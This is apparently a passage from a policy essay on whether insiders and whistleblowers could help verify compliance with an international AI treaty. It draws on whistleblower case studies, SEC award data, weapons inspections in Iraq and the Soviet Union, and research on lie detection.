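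If the only teams able to defeat the hardware are small, carefully chosen and loyal, insiders might still expose half of all violations but none of the ones the hardware missed. Together, the two methods would then miss 20 percent of violations, and the whistleblower program would catch no additional ones. The combined miss rate could also be lower than 10 percent. If tampering with the hardware brings in extra people who might talk, insiders might miss only 30 percent of the violations that the hardware missed.

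| Out of 100 imagined violations | Missed by hardware | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 20 | 10 |
| The same loyal team defeats both | 20 | 20 |
| Tampering creates more witnesses | 20 | 6 |

These percentages would also vary by type of violation. Sensors in declared data centers would miss everything at a hidden site filled with smuggled chips. Unless chip tracking or some other check exposed the site, the Verifier would have only the insiders' 50 percent chance of detecting it, and a rational violator would prefer the hidden site to a route with a 10 percent chance of success.

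A loyal team is most dangerous when one government controls everyone involved. A state can choose the engineers on its secret project and the technicians who tamper with chips in its own data centers, but it has much less control over employees of a foreign chipmaker or equipment supplier. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through several countries, so a Prover that needs help from abroad to defeat the hardware may have to trust people it can't vet or easily threaten.

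## Evidence on whether insiders know, speak and are believed

An insider can expose a violation only if they know about it, decide to report it and convince somebody. No AI treaty has tested this, so the evidence comes from simple probability calculations, whistleblowers in other fields and weapons inspections.

### How many people have to keep the secret

Invented percentages can illustrate the effect of group size. Suppose 287 people, the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4, know about a violation, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99 to the power of 287, or about 6 percent, so the chance of at least one report is about 94 percent. If the state instead uses 20 vetted people, each with a 0.1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report falls to about 2 percent.

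| Imagined group | Each person's yearly chance of reporting | At least one report within a year | At least one report within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 287 people | 1% | 94% | 51% |
| 85 people | 1% | 57% | 19% |
| 20 vetted people | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |

The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, which is doubtful. People on a secret project share an employer, a security service and probably a view of the rival state, so if one stays silent, the others are likely to as well. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the government has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each of the 287 has a 2 percent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one report drops from 94 percent to about 50 percent. Adding people hardly helps in this case, because the chance of a report can't exceed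 50 percent however many people know.

AI that does research work could also shrink the group. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's own research. In October the agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

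The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. This is a problem for personnel-based verification, because someone who monitors a forbidden run for weeks would be a very good witness, and agents could take over that job. However, the tasks were only a few hours long, so their success rates don't establish how many researchers a project could do without. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI itself maintains that humans are still central to AI development.

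The leaders, data center crews and overseers whom Baker and colleagues expect to remain could still expose a hidden data center. They would be less likely to reveal a false declaration about a known site. Its maintenance crew would see the same machines whether or not the run was legal, and the remaining leaders might have ordered the violation themselves.

Scher thinks automating AI research could make verification both harder and easier. Automated researchers are easy to copy and harder to find than human ones, especially if they are small models that run on consumer hardware. But a Verifier could monitor them much more closely, because intensively monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

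### Who reports, and how soon

The best evidence on why people speak comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, gathering interviews, news reports and academic work. Baker is also the lead author of the RAND paper.

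At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often mixed with others. At least a third also held a grudge. Money was a motive in 27 percent of cases, but this is weak evidence of how well rewards work, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker favor rewards, citing a review of experiments in which payment made people more likely to report. They acknowledge conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives.

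Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure includes only confirmed cases, and the upper one adds those where Beri and Baker could not tell whether retaliation had occurred. Employers unjustly fired 20 to 30 percent, and at least four people received death threats. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43 percent of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on a report was nearly as common. A treaty body might therefore attract more tips by investigating them visibly and quickly, although visible action can also help an employer work out who talked.

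Six of the 30 cases came from the intelligence field, so people in secret government work do sometimes speak out, even without a program designed for them. Between 20 and 33 percent of all the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing, which suggests that an engineer who joins a forbidden project might still report it. A treaty that threatened every participant with prison might discourage her from coming forward.

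The sample has a serious bias, which Beri and Baker discuss at length. Every case involves someone who reported successfully and became well known. The study therefore can't show what share of insiders who know about wrongdoing ever report it, a figure required for the sum above, or how often governments silenced whistleblowers before anyone heard of the case. Some 73 percent of the cases took place in the United States, where whistleblowers could go to newspapers, courts or Congress. An engineer in an authoritarian state may have none of these options.

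Only four of the 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to the sample, since a named whistleblower makes a better news story, and partly to stress that impaired people's judgment. All four were anonymous at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified.

Whistleblowers may also report too late. At least 67 percent of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That would be fast enough to expose a data center that takes years to build and use, but a three-month training run could be over well before then. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, who in a state-run project might be one of the officials responsible for the violation. At least 83 percent of the whistleblowers eventually went to an outsider, but this took more time. In the 19 cases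 where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years.

The regular visits in the RAND program could shorten the delay, but if they were annual, a run could start and finish between visits.

The SEC, the US financial markets regulator, provides evidence on a larger scale. It made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), published by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. It made 48 awards in 2025 and 47 in 2024. Smoak puts the total value of the 2025 awards at $60 million, a tenth of the $600 million that the RAND paper gives for 2023. Potential whistleblowers can't count on a steady level of payment even from an established program.

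The SEC's results show that many people will report when a government invites, protects and pays them, but not what share of securities fraud goes unreported.

### What inspectors may ask

Arms control offers a closer comparison, but its existing interview rights are narrower than the AI proposals require. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher cites as a precedent, lets inspectors interview facility staff in the presence of representatives of the inspected state, who may object to questions they consider irrelevant. Like the supervised interviews in the AI proposals, this gives staff little chance to volunteer a secret. The convention also lets states request short-notice challenge inspections of any facility, but no state has ever done so.

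The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements give nuclear inspectors access to nuclear material, facilities and records, but no general right to question scientists in private. For years the agency asked to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist it linked to Iran's past weapons work, and Iran refused.

### Iraq

Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, gave UN inspectors in Iraq much stronger rights. It entitled them to interview anyone in private, at a place of their choosing, and to take interviewees and their families abroad. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI want similar terms for an AI agreement.

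Few Iraqis agreed to talk to inspectors alone. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and missile inspections, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the people his team had invited would speak only with an Iraqi official present. He suggested they might want proof that they had said nothing their government disliked. By March, 10 of the 38 people asked had accepted private interviews on the inspectors' terms. Blix called some of the early ones informative, but warned it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq.

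This supports the Oxford argument that a state can defeat interviews through fear, even when inspectors have full rights on paper. Fear could also make a compliant state look guilty, a danger that the Oxford appendix doesn't discuss at length. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the US-led invasion, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded in 2004 that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Most of the reluctant scientists therefore had no current arsenal to hide. An AI treaty that treated every refused interview as a breach could wrongly implicate a repressive state that was keeping the agreement.

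Defectors had been more useful in the 1990s. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. His defection forced Iraq to make disclosures that four years of inspections had not. Iraq admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and handed over a huge collection of documents it claimed to have found on Kamel's chicken farm.

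However, inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, by tracing its imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. This is a reason to combine information from insiders with physical accounting, as both the RAND and Oxford researchers propose.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. US officials later cited his defection to argue for war but left out this claim. Proof of a violation is much easier to act on than an insider's assurance that there isn't one, particularly when the listener already suspects the state. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after he was promised a pardon, and was killed within days.

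An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999, did great damage by falsely telling German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The United States presented his story to the Security Council in February 2003. In 2005, a presidential commission on US intelligence found that he had supplied virtually all the intelligence on these laboratories and had invented it. He told *The Guardian* in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

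Germany did not let CIA officers question Curveball until 2004, after the invasion of Iraq, and they concluded that he was lying. An AI program that protects a source's identity can likewise prevent the people who rely on him from testing his account. MIRI's draft treaty offers asylum to honest insiders, but the prospect of asylum could also give people a reason to lie.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

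The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while it was expanding its own program. The program employed many thousands of people (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012), some of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

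In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He revealed how large and advanced the program was. The US and British governments confronted Soviet leaders with the information, and their experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

Pasechnik's case shows that an insider can expose what satellites and other intelligence have failed to establish for well over a decade. But the program had run for all that time with thousands of people involved, which is evidence against the idea that a large group can't keep a secret.

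A rough calculation shows that the 1 percent assumption fits the Soviet program badly. If 10,000 people worked on it for 15 years and only one made a decisive disclosure, the rate was one per 150,000 person-years, or about 0.0007 percent per person per year. At that rate, a group of 287 would have a 0.2 percent chance of producing a report in a year. The estimate is crude, since Western agencies had other sources and many workers knew only a fragment of the program. It also describes a country with closed borders and no safe way to report. Regular, private visits might raise the rate a great deal, but the Soviet government would have had to agree to them.

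The 1991 visits give some evidence that interviews can work. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a laboratory worker at the Vector institute in Siberia told the British inspector David Kelly that the staff were working with smallpox. The institute's managers denied it. Interviewers hope to find such contradictions, and this one came from an unplanned conversation with a junior employee. But Pasechnik had already told the visitors what to look for.

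### Telling true reports from false ones

Interviewers could more easily use such contradictions if they could tell who was lying. The best-known machine for detecting lies is the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council found that polygraph tests about specific incidents could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for screening employees.

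The council illustrated the problem by imagining a workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail, but they would miss eight of the spies if they set it to fail only about 40 innocent employees.

The same would happen if inspectors under an AI agreement screened 5,000 researchers, five of whom worked on a secret project. The more sensitive setting would flag four of the five, along with roughly 800 innocent colleagues. Asking about a specific event, such as whether someone visited a particular site in March, would probably work better than asking everyone about violations in general.

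People are also poor at detecting lies without machines. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people judged truth and lies correctly 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Newer software does somewhat better in the laboratory. In a 2024 study by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model correctly classified about 67 percent of written statements about people's weekend plans. That is still far too unreliable for accusing a state of breaking a treaty, and trained officials defending a secret project may lie better than volunteers describing their weekend plans.

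Interviewers do better when they already hold evidence. In a 2006 experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, police trainees questioned people who had or had not committed a mock theft. Trainees taught to withhold the evidence until the suspect had given an account judged 85 percent of cases correctly, compared with 56 percent for the others. This was one small experiment, but it suggests how hardware checks could help interviewers. An interviewer with a chip's activity records could ask what the chip had been doing and reveal the records only after hearing the answer.

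Researchers who favor using insiders for verification disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. Scher ranks such research seventh among his eight measures against covert projects. He accepts that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues do not recommend the research because they fear abuse, and that fear seems particularly justified here. A government with a reliable lie detector could ask each employee returning from the Verifier's office whether she had reported anything, which would destroy the secrecy that the whistleblower program depends on.

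A Verifier can instead compare a report with other information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares a state's nuclear declarations with what inspectors find and with other information, including public sources and information from other states. A similar system for AI could include an insider's tip as one item among many. This protects against a lone fabricator only if the other items are independent, because several governments may unknowingly be repeating the same source.

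Checking tips takes staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid 47 whistleblowers, as Beri and Baker note. Tips that earned no award may still have been true, because some true tips are too vague to use and awards often come years after the report. Critics consider the program badly understaffed, with 30 to 50 employees to sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI treaty body would probably receive far fewer tips, but a rival state could send false ones to waste the body's time or provoke intrusive inspections.

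Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to punishment. They draw on economic work by Yehonatan Givati, which implies that if false reports succeed often enough, a company will expect a fine whether or not it obeys the law, and so will have less reason to obey it. Likewise, a government that expected sanctions because of false accusations would gain less by keeping the agreement.
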